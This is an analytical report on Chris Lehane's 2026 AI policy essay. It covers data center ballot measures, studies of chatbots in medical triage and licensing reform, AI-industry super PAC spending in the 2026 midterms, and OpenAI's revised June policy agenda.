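Opposition to data centers became a campaign issue in both parties. Republican Senator Josh Hawley raised concerns about electricity rates in 2025, while President Trump defended the industry (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*). In a Gallup poll, about 71% of adults opposed building data centers in their area, according to McDowell News' *Data center politics*.

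Some state politicians went as far as Sanders. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, and data center opponents then turned to local ballot measures, according to MultiState. In Ohio, campaigners began collecting signatures for a statewide ban on data centers larger than 25 MW. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

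Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had encouraged the industry, told the state's environmental regulator on September 21 to stop issuing data center permits. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, who went on to win the election, promised a moratorium until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights.

By early October, one in five ads from Democratic candidates or groups mentioned data centers, according to Stanciuc's summary of Lehane's pre-election memo. Most of the ads criticizing data centers that month ran in Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas, where companies are planning and building the sites. In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated Jon Husted, whom he had called "the face of data centers."

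The debate had shifted since January, and in his memo Lehane no longer assumed that good projects would prevent any opposition. He warned Democrats that supporting a moratorium could become "the 2028 version of the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq", a popular position that later damaged the politicians who took it. In his scenario, the United States loses its lead to China within six months because it lacks computing power.

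A national moratorium lasting years would probably reduce the United States' lead. The six-month claim is harder to believe, because existing data centers would keep running and a halt to construction would mostly reduce computing power later. Lehane also wrote that OpenAI had found likely Chinese influence operations spreading claims that AI construction was raising household electricity bills. China may well be amplifying the complaint, but PJM's market monitor supports it for the PJM region.

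### The local ballot measures

On November 3, voters in ten states sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to a count by the reference site Ballotpedia (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). The count combines limits that passed with measures favorable to data centers that failed.

| Type of measure | Passed | Failed |
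|---|---|---|
| Binding limits on data centers | 25 | 1 |
| Advisory statements against data centers | 2 | 0 |
| Binding measures that favored data centers | 0 | 6 |
| Advisory statements for data centers | 0 | 7 |

The 25 binding limits include five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Others are milder. Grove City, Ohio, will hold a public vote on very large developments, and Perry, Ohio, will require financial guarantees from developers who want certain tax breaks. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centers.

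The headline count slightly overstates the number of separate decisions. Nine of the votes were advisory, and four concerned parcels in Wilmington, Ohio, for one proposed $6 billion data center, according to an earlier version of Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Data centers lost 28 of 29 votes if Wilmington is counted once and the advisory votes are excluded.

The places that held these votes were not a random sample, since measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry about a project, and 21 of the 41 votes were in Ohio. But national surveys also show opposition. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, and 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

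Voters had also favored limits in all six local measures earlier in the year. One was in Port Washington, Wisconsin, which has a Stargate site, where 66% voted in April to require public approval for large tax-financing districts. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, were due to decide three more measures in December.

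A local ban protects residents from noise, water use and construction, but it does little for their electricity bills if the developer moves to another town on the same grid. State restrictions could have a much larger effect. Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to restrict data centers have about 45% of planned US capacity. Texas matters most to OpenAI, whose partners are building the 1.8-GW Stargate Frontier site there. The legislative session that could settle the state's rules ends in mid-2027.

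## AI in health care and looser occupational licensing

In his sixth proposal, "Transform healthcare and science", Lehane argues that laws should let every family use AI to improve its health now. He predicts that AI will change the cost of care so much that the old fights over public and private health care will become obsolete. He asks for looser licensing in his second proposal, writing that outdated licensing rules "make no sense" in an AI economy except as a barrier. He says that with "modest reforms", a union electrician could do engineering work on a home build and a home health worker could deliver primary care.

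The home health worker example depends on both proposals. AI would have to give sound medical advice to someone with little training, and state law would have to let that person act on it.

### Where the 500,000 messages come from

Lehane writes that families in "healthcare deserts" already rely on AI "for better outcomes" and send over 500,000 health messages a week. The number comes from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), published the same month as his essay. Over four weeks in late 2025, OpenAI counted an average of more than 580,000 health-related ChatGPT messages a week from places more than a 30-minute drive from a general or children's hospital.

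That definition measures distance from a hospital, which is only one obstacle to getting care. It includes families who live 35 minutes from a hospital but next door to a good clinic, and excludes uninsured families who live across the street from a hospital. The total is also uncertain. OpenAI lists the messages by state "in a sample month", and the state figures add up to about 555,000. If that is a monthly total, the weekly average was closer to 130,000. The table may be mislabeled, but OpenAI does not explain the difference.

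Even an accurate count of messages would not show better outcomes, because people who are confused or getting sicker may send more messages than people who get a clear answer. OpenAI also emphasizes that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Those hours leave out 15 of the day's 24, so about 63 percent of conversations would fall outside them even if people used the service evenly throughout the day.

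Lehane is right that many people use chatbots this way, though estimates vary. In an OpenAI survey, three in five US adults had used AI for their health in the previous three months. In a 2026 poll by the health research group KFF, cited in *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), 32% had done so in the previous year. Of those users, 41%, or about 13% of all adults, said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. For them, a chatbot's mistake could mean a missed emergency or an unnecessary trip to the hospital.

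### How well people do with a chatbot's help

The most informative experiment used models from 2024, so its scores are out of date, but it revealed a problem that tests of models alone cannot detect. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from staying home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search.

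When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

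Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that in 16, the user's first message left out important details. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

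The participants were acting out someone else's illness, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously. Newer models are also better at medicine. But the study gives reason not to infer from a model's exam scores that patients will benefit. Simulated patients played by AI got better results than the human participants, and their results only weakly predicted how real people did.

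*Keeping Patients First* (2026), OpenAI's April plan for health policy, cites a more favorable study of more than 155,000 adults who were eligible for HIV prevention drugs. Those who used a chatbot built on OpenAI's models started the drugs at three times the rate of those who did not. People who choose to chat about a drug are probably more interested in taking it, so the chatbot may have caused only part of the difference.

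### Triage tests of 2026 models

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. It overestimated the urgency of about 65% of the cases that people could have managed at home.

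The 52% figure is less reliable than it looks. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that it comes from only four cases, two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis, each in 16 variations. The original test also made the chatbot answer with a letter from A to D and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models from early 2026 on the basic version of the same cases and varied the format.

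| Patient's message | Model's answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | One letter | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

Every error in the free-text condition, which had the worst result, was advice to get care the same day, and the scoring counted that as too slow for an emergency. Many of the answers also told the patient to go to the emergency room if certain symptoms were present. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, however, three models did much better in free text than when they had to choose a letter. Neither the 52% nor the 17% is therefore a reliable estimate of how often a chatbot fails a patient in danger.

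Across all 60 cases, the six models gave an acceptable answer to the original prompt about 82% of the time. All eight of their errors on the four emergencies came from a single asthma case that described symptoms without test results. This matters for regulation because a good average can hide a consistent failure on one dangerous condition.

Hua and colleagues tested whether models ask for more information when they should. They split medical conversations into stages and had 11 models respond to what the patient had disclosed so far. The right response could be to ask a question or to recommend self-care, an ordinary appointment or urgent care. Even when instructed to be brief, safe and focused on action, the models asked for more information in only 33.5% of the cases that called for it, and more often recommended care too soon.

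In one example, a user told ChatGPT only that they felt dizzy. The reply listed things to do at home, more than a dozen warning signs and several possible causes before asking any questions. A patient might still have found the answer useful. The scores are also rough, because GPT-5.5 both helped write the test cases and graded the responses. But the same weakness hurt the British participants, since a patient who leaves out an important symptom needs a chatbot that will ask about it.

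### AI in the hands of health workers

A trained worker might solve that problem by knowing what to tell the AI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested this at 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. The researchers randomly gave 52 of 103 officers an AI tool that checked their notes during visits and warned them about possible mistakes. The officers saw 9,691 patients in the trial between April and July 2025.

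Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI may have a small benefit but is unlikely to have a large one. Experts rated the officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the AI group, and the AI cost about four cents per patient.

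The officers had years of medical training and were working in their usual clinics, but they often did not follow the AI's good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6%.

The results also bear on Lehane's claim about costs. Four cents is very little, but consultations took a median of 11 minutes with or without the AI, so the clinics saved no staff time. Most US health spending goes to hospitals, professionals and drugs, which a cheap answer does not replace. Chatbots could even raise costs if they send too many healthy people to the doctor. OpenAI itself proposes pilots in Medicare, Medicaid and public hospitals to find out whether AI lowers costs, which is more cautious than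 Lehane's prediction. Even if care became much cheaper, Americans would still disagree about who should pay for it.

### What the law restricts

No federal law stops an adult from asking a chatbot about a rash, so it is unclear which laws Lehane wants to change for families. Most of the legal limits apply to companies and professionals.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A general chatbot can avoid this regulation if its maker does not market it for those purposes, even though people use it for them. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress also exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for the advice. The exemption does not cover software for patients.

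On January 6, 2026, the FDA said in guidance that it would ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to health professionals, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The agency had previously treated such tools as devices, while exempting some that offered a list of options. It reissued the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on January 29. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that many existing policies remained and that the revision was not a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

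The FDA still has a bigger decision to make, which is how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. It asked for comments on August 18 (FDA, 2026). Its discussion paper would sort these devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supports the idea but warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools. The FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice (RAPS's *GenAI*). Some lawyers also question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, because states traditionally decide who may practice medicine, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

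OpenAI's main request is that the FDA stop evaluating general-purpose medical AI one disease at a time. It argues that proving performance on every possible disease is neither feasible nor necessary, and wants the agency to rely on representative cases and monitoring after release. The claim that full testing is infeasible is persuasive, since a chatbot can discuss thousands of conditions, but the asthma case shows the danger of treating it as unnecessary. A sensible compromise would be to test a sample of ordinary complaints and require separate results for emergencies in which a delay can kill.

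Some states also limit AI in health care. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy and barred licensed therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions, though they can use it for paperwork. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits AI products from implying that they are licensed health professionals, and OpenAI supports such a ban. In January, by contrast, Utah let the startup Doctronic use AI to renew some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, after an initial period in which doctors review the renewals. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act, would let AI prescribe drugs if the FDA had cleared the AI and the state agreed.

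Privacy law is weaker than many patients assume. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but generally not companies that offer chatbots directly to consumers. A lab result can therefore lose HIPAA's protection when a patient uploads it to a chatbot. The Federal Trade Commission can act if the company breaks its privacy promises or fails to report a breach, and a few states, including Washington, have stronger rules for consumer health data. OpenAI says companies outside HIPAA should encrypt health data, give users control over it and disclose whether they train models on it. If Lehane wants a law that helps families use AI for their health, requiring these practices would be a good start.

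### What loosening a license has done before

Licensing makes it illegal to do a job without the state's permission, which usually requires a degree, an exam and fees. It is supposed to protect customers who cannot judge quality for themselves. It also limits competition, and members of a profession often sit on the board that regulates it. In a 2015 review, the Obama White House found that only two of 12 studies linked stricter licensing to better quality, while most of the studies of prices found that stricter licensing raised them.

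Nurse practitioners provide the best test of Lehane's idea because states have changed the rules for them at different times. They are registered nurses with a graduate degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. Scope-of-practice rules determine which of these tasks they may do and whether a doctor must supervise them. More than half of states now let them practice independently.

In a 2016 study comparing states with stricter and looser rules, Morris Kleiner and colleagues found that restrictions on nurse practitioners raised the price of a child's routine checkup by 3–16%. They found no effect on infant mortality or on malpractice insurance premiums, which would tend to rise if care became more dangerous. Looser rules also seem to improve access. Jeffrey Traczynski and Victoria Udalova found in 2018 that adults in states that let nurse practitioners practice independently had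 more routine checkups and made fewer emergency visits for conditions that primary care can manage.

Strong evidence supports the quality of routine care by nurses. In a trial published in 2000, Mary Mundinger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,316 patients in New York to nurse practitioners or doctors with the same authority, and the two groups' health was similar six months later. A 2018 Cochrane review of 18 randomized trials concluded that patients treated by nurses instead of primary care doctors probably had similar or better health outcomes.

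Nurse practitioners may do worse than doctors on harder cases. David Chan and Yiqun Chen studied emergency departments run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, which let nurse practitioners work without supervision. Patients treated by nurse practitioners stayed 11% longer and had 20% more preventable hospitalizations than similar patients treated by doctors. But performance varied so much within each profession that many nurse practitioners did better than many doctors, so a license is a crude measure of skill.

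This research supports letting well-trained people do more of what they already know how to do. It supports Lehane's example much less, because a home health worker usually has a small fraction of a nurse practitioner's training. Federal rules require at least 75 hours of training for home health aides at agencies that Medicare pays.

The electrician example is less radical. Engineers generally need a degree, several years of experience and two exams before they can approve plans on their own. But many states exempt ordinary houses from some of these requirements, and building codes contain standard designs that a builder can follow without an engineer. An inspector checks the work before anyone moves in. Under those conditions, AI could plausibly help an electrician with load calculations. Structural work is riskier because a faulty beam may not fail for years.

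### Whether AI can make up for training

The closest evidence for the home health worker is an encouraging study from Lesotho. *Lay community health worker-led care with mobile decision support for uncontrolled hypertension* (Gerber, Sanchez-Samaniego et al., 2026) covered 547 adults with high blood pressure in 97 remote villages. In about half of the villages, lay health workers followed an app's instructions to prescribe a two-drug pill and adjust the dose. In the others, they referred patients to a clinic. After a year, 58% of the first group had their blood pressure under control, compared with 48% of the second, and the study found no relevant difference in safety.

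Most of the benefit probably came from bringing treatment to people's homes. More than half of the villages were over 10 kilometers from a clinic or separated from one by a mountain or river. Among patients who were not taking medication at the start, 88% of those seen by a village worker began treatment, compared with 37% of those given a referral. Lehane makes a similar argument about rural America, that a less qualified person nearby may be better than a doctor the patient never sees.

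But the app applied fixed rules to one condition, which a blood pressure cuff can measure. Primary care also includes patients whose tiredness could come from grief, anemia or cancer. Even for diabetes, a related trial, *Community health worker-led versus facility-based type 2 diabetes care in rural Lesotho*, was too small to reach a firm conclusion.

| Worker | Basic training | Evidence for independent or AI-assisted care |
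|---|---|---|
| US home health aide | At least 75 hours | None from these trials |
| Lesotho health worker | Six weeks | Better control of blood pressure, with a rule-based app |
| Kenyan clinical officer | Three years | Better records with AI, no clear effect on treatment failure |
| US nurse practitioner | Nursing and graduate degrees | Similar results to doctors in routine primary care, without AI |

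A chatbot that can discuss any symptom is more useful than the app in Lesotho, but its mistakes are harder to notice. In Kenya, the expert panel rated 4.2% of the AI's serious warnings at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Suppose an AI gives unsafe advice to 42 of every 1,000 patients, and a clinician would catch three-quarters of these errors while an aide would catch a quarter. About 11 patients would get bad advice with a clinician checking, and about 32 with an aide. These catch rates are invented, and doctors may catch fewer errors than this. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, doctors' diagnostic scores fell by 14 percentage points when researchers deliberately put errors in some of the AI's suggestions.

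If a better model made a tenth as many mistakes, about one patient would get bad advice with the clinician and three with the aide, and the aide's shorter travel time might easily outweigh the difference. The worker's main job would then be to examine patients, take measurements and describe them accurately to the AI. That still takes skill, as the British trial showed, but a state could teach and test it much faster than it could train a nurse.

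### Liability and the professions' objections

Lehane does not say who would be liable if a home health worker followed bad advice from an AI. Under malpractice law, a patient can sue a clinician who falls below the standards of the profession, and the clinician has insurance to pay the claim. Nurse practitioners accepted that liability along with the right to practice independently. An aide has no comparable professional standard for diagnosis and usually no money to pay damages, so a patient would have to sue the employer or the AI company. Courts have not settled when software companies are liable for medical advice.

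Health care providers want AI developers to bear more of the responsibility. Their groups have told the FDA that developers are best equipped to evaluate these tools and should answer for their safety and performance, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). OpenAI puts more emphasis on the clinician, writing in its April plan that human practitioners "remain ultimately responsible for diagnosis, treatment decisions, and medical accountability". That rule is reasonable when a doctor can judge the AI's advice, but it would be unfair to an aide who was using the AI because they could not make such judgments themselves.

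The American Medical Association, the largest doctors' group, has long opposed independent practice by nurse practitioners. It points out that doctors complete at least 12,000 hours of clinical training, while nurse practitioners may have fewer than 1,000. It wants doctors to lead teams in which others do part of the work. Nurses' unions object that hospitals will use AI to replace experienced nurses with cheaper staff and present the change as innovation.

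Reformers reply that doctors have a financial interest in limiting competition and that hours of training are a poor substitute for evidence about patients. The Federal Trade Commission made a similar case in 2014, when it urged states not to require doctors to supervise advanced practice nurses unless they had a good safety reason. The trials of routine care favor the reformers on nurse practitioners. The doctors' objection is much stronger for aides who use chatbots, because there is no comparable body of trials.

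OpenAI's April plan is much more cautious than Lehane's essay. The plan accepts that states regulate medicine through licensing and does not call for home health workers to deliver primary care. It proposes "regulatory sandboxes", in which a state waives specified rules for a limited time while clinicians test an AI system. Regulators could stop a test that proved dangerous, and patients whose cases were too risky would go to a qualified professional.

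A sandbox would be a good way to test Lehane's example. A state could let aides manage high blood pressure with an AI's help, as in Lesotho, and compare their patients' results with those of patients who got the usual referral. If the aides' patients did well, the state could add other conditions. To make the test fair to patients and aides, the state would need to decide beforehand who pays for injuries and require the company to report the AI's errors.

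## The midterm results and OpenAI's later policy agendas

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, and opposition to data centers helped shape key races, according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). Lehane did not name the candidates who had asked him for advice, so it is hard to tell whether his advice affected any campaign.

### Whether candidates took up the advice

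Several politicians running in 2026 had supported ideas like Lehane's before he published the January essay. In October 2025, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia co-sponsored the GUARD Act, which would require age checks and ban companion bots for minors. The next month, he and Josh Hawley introduced their bill on reporting AI layoffs. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado supports a workforce data bill that dates from December. Senator Marsha Blackburn, running for governor of Tennessee, first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reported that OpenAI endorsed that bill only in 2026, so in her case the company took up the candidate's idea.

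In *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, Gardels describes Democrats, Republicans and technology companies as converging on some kind of public stake in AI wealth. But neither of the senators with plans for AI funds, Bernie Sanders and Mark Kelly, was up for election in 2026.

Many candidates did the opposite of what Lehane recommended on data centers. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress and governor ran ads against data centers or technology companies, according to an analysis quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). In his November essay, Lehane conceded that candidates had "little room" to support AI infrastructure. A Democrat who gave Lehane's stump speech and added his fifth proposal would have been calling for massive investment in data centers that colleagues were promising to stop.

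Critics had more to say about OpenAI's April paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which presented several of the same ideas under the company's own name. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* argued that calling AI an economic necessity was a good way to gain paying subscribers, and that OpenAI seemed less interested in enacting its proposals than in daring Democrats to stand in the way of progress. Matt Calkins, who runs the software company Appian, objected that the paper assumes AI will create a great deal of wealth "when today it's spending a ton of wealth". Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth*, which interviewed him, said most of the plan was unlikely to become law under Trump.

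### Leading the Future and Public First

While Lehane was giving advice, people at OpenAI and its competitors were paying for ads. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with plans to spend $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that it would help friendly candidates in both parties, oppose those it thought were holding the industry back, and stay close to the views of David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have given it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, have given $25 million together.

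Public First, its main opponent, followed a few months later. It wants stronger safeguards and had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm on the condition that it fund public education, not elections, though a gift like that can free other money for campaigns. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million himself, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

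The networks disagree less about policy than their spending suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that both support some regulation, including protections for children, but differ most on preemption. Leading the Future wants one national framework. Brad Carson, who heads Public First's nonprofit, has fought attempts to override state laws but told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law.

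In its June agenda, OpenAI took nearly the same position as Carson, supporting overriding state rules on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. On this question, the company's stated policy was at least as close to that of the network its competitor funds as to that of the one its president funds.

### OpenAI's account of its distance from the super PAC

On June 1, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had not given money to any super PAC, candidate or campaign. It said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations".

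Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* argues that this account is incomplete. Lehane was among those who advised on setting up the super PAC and its nonprofit arm, Build American AI. People in AI policy believe he also picked Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, and neither organization denied it when Transformer asked. In May, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had texted Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. He later added that the corporate funders "all have a say".

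Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Vlasto and his co-leader made all the decisions. OpenAI said Lehane had been consulted at the start and was not currently involved.

Super PACs must disclose their donors, so a gift from OpenAI to Leading the Future's super PAC should appear in its filings, but Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors. Leamer's message contradicts the denials unless he was speaking loosely about Brockman's money. The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of "outright lies". The evidence better supports the narrower criticism that OpenAI's statement about its distance from Leading the Future omitted that its own policy chief had helped create the group.

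In May, some OpenAI employees questioned Lehane about the super PAC at a meeting that one of them described to Transformer as tense. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Alex Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, three candidates who support AI regulation, according to Inc. (2026). Employees also gave to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stronger rules. It had raised about $740,000 by the end of June, while Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised nearly $76 million.

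Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported on October 1 that Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million and had called the matter "so much of a distraction". Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes the decision to pressure from employees. A few days later, the conservative site Townhall reported that Altman had acknowledged that the industry's political spending had failed (Charles, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*). Altman was speaking a month before the election, so he was judging the primaries and the public mood, not the final results.

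### The contest over Alex Bores

Bores, a New York state assemblymember, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, and ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge counted a slightly lower total of $21.3 million from election filings. By his figures, that was 42% of the networks' spending on primaries.

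Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future got the outcome it wanted, but its money probably did not decide the race, since Bores's side spent nearly twice as much supporting him. The result also did little for the group's policy goals, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too.

By then, Leading the Future had come to support the weaker version of the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed after persuading legislators to reduce its penalties and reporting requirements. CNBC reported that the super PAC opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stricter version. Such spending may be meant to warn other legislators, which is how the crypto industry's Fairshake used its money in 2024, but the warning only works if politicians expect to lose when the industry opposes them.

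### The general election results

After the primaries, the AI groups mostly stayed out of close races. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Rick Claypool of the advocacy group Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised the data center buildout. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

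News reports often combine AI money with crypto money. Molly White, a writer who tracks both, counted about $170 million from crypto groups and $79 million from AI groups, with the AI money spread over 68 House and Senate seats. The table lists only AI money, in competitive races settled by the morning after the election. The figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and include some spending from the primaries.

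| Race | AI group | Spending | Candidate | Group's side won? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.1 million | For Darline Graham (R) | No |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $1 million | For Mike Rogers (R) | No |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 | For Rhett Marques (R) | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 | For Susan Collins (R) | No |
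| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 | For Laurie Buckhout (R) | No |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 | For Ashley Hinson (R) | No |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups, including Alliance for a Better Future | $81,000 | For Roger Marshall (R) | No |
| Colorado 8th District | You Can Push Back | $977,000 | For Manny Rutinel (D) | Yes |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 | Against Laurie Buckhout (R) | Yes |
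| Colorado 8th District | Public First | $600,000 | Against Gabe Evans (R) | Yes |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000 | For Pete Ricketts (R) | Yes |

About three-quarters of this money, $7.6 million of $10.1 million, went to the losing side. Stan puts the South Carolina figure higher, at $4.8 million, which would make the losing share slightly larger. Annie Andrews had called Graham, her opponent, "Data Center Darline".

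The groups that want stricter rules did better than Leading the Future, which lost both of its races in the table, but the candidates' party explains almost all of the results. Seven of the eight efforts to elect a Republican failed, and all three efforts to elect a Democrat or defeat a Republican succeeded. In a year when Republicans were losing Senate seats in Kansas and South Carolina, an AI group that backed Republicans in close races was likely to lose, regardless of what voters thought of AI.

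A group's success rate in safe seats is very weak evidence of its influence. Fairshake told a crypto newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million went to losers. It spent heavily in Ohio, where crypto groups spent more than $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. Leading the Future's primary record, 25 wins in the 26 decided races where it backed someone, may look impressive for the same reason.

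Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That reading suits a network that also had losses. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans supported by either network lost.

### How much AI mattered to voters

Surveys give very different impressions of how much AI mattered to voters. In the NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Lehane mentions polling in which 65% said AI would be important to their choice. Both questions named AI, and people readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster brings it up. Ranking issues is a harder test, and AI did not appear in Gallup's tracking poll of the issues most important to voters when McGuire checked it for *The Coming AI Backlash*.

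None of these figures compares AI directly with the cost of living. The two are also hard to separate because higher electricity bills were one of the main complaints about data centers. Lehane called data centers a proxy for worries about affordability, corporate power and communities losing control.

The evidence that voters were uneasy about the speed of AI is much better. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. This is compatible with Lehane's finding that only 24% wanted a pause, since someone can want a slower pace without wanting a stop. But it fits badly with his January stump speech, which described people who would "slow or stop AI" as one of two extremes that fail working people.

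### What OpenAI kept and dropped by June

OpenAI had begun to move away from the January essay long before the election. In April it went further on taxes than Lehane, who had treated a billionaire's tax as a less serious idea than public ownership. In a paper that month, OpenAI suggested higher taxes on corporate income, on the capital gains of the richest and perhaps on lasting profits from AI (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*). It also compared the moment to the Progressive Era and the New Deal, when reformers wrote new rules for an industrial economy.

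OpenAI listed its priorities again on June 3, in an agenda that was much closer to a lobbying program. It kept most of Lehane's subjects but weakened many of the promises.

| Subject | January essay | June agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI | Guaranteed before 2030 | Affordable access |
| Workers | $147,000 income goal, real-time productivity data, a share of the gains | Training and "workforce transparency measures" |
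| Ownership | Public holds about a third of AI companies | Public wealth funds, as part of a later agenda |
| Children | Verified ages, time limits, no companion bots | Age assurance, parental controls and audits |
| Data centers | Should lower electricity costs | Should pay the costs they add |
| Health care | Laws that help families use AI | Not mentioned |
| Occupational licensing | Looser rules | Not mentioned |
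| Frontier safety | One clause, under child protection | First priority |

OpenAI has not abandoned every item missing from the list. It wrote that the list was not exhaustive, and it had published a separate health care plan in April. The omission of the $147,000 target and the one-third stake is more significant, because these were the boldest proposals Lehane had asked candidates to support. OpenAI also added subjects that he had left out, including deepfakes and labels for AI-generated images and video.

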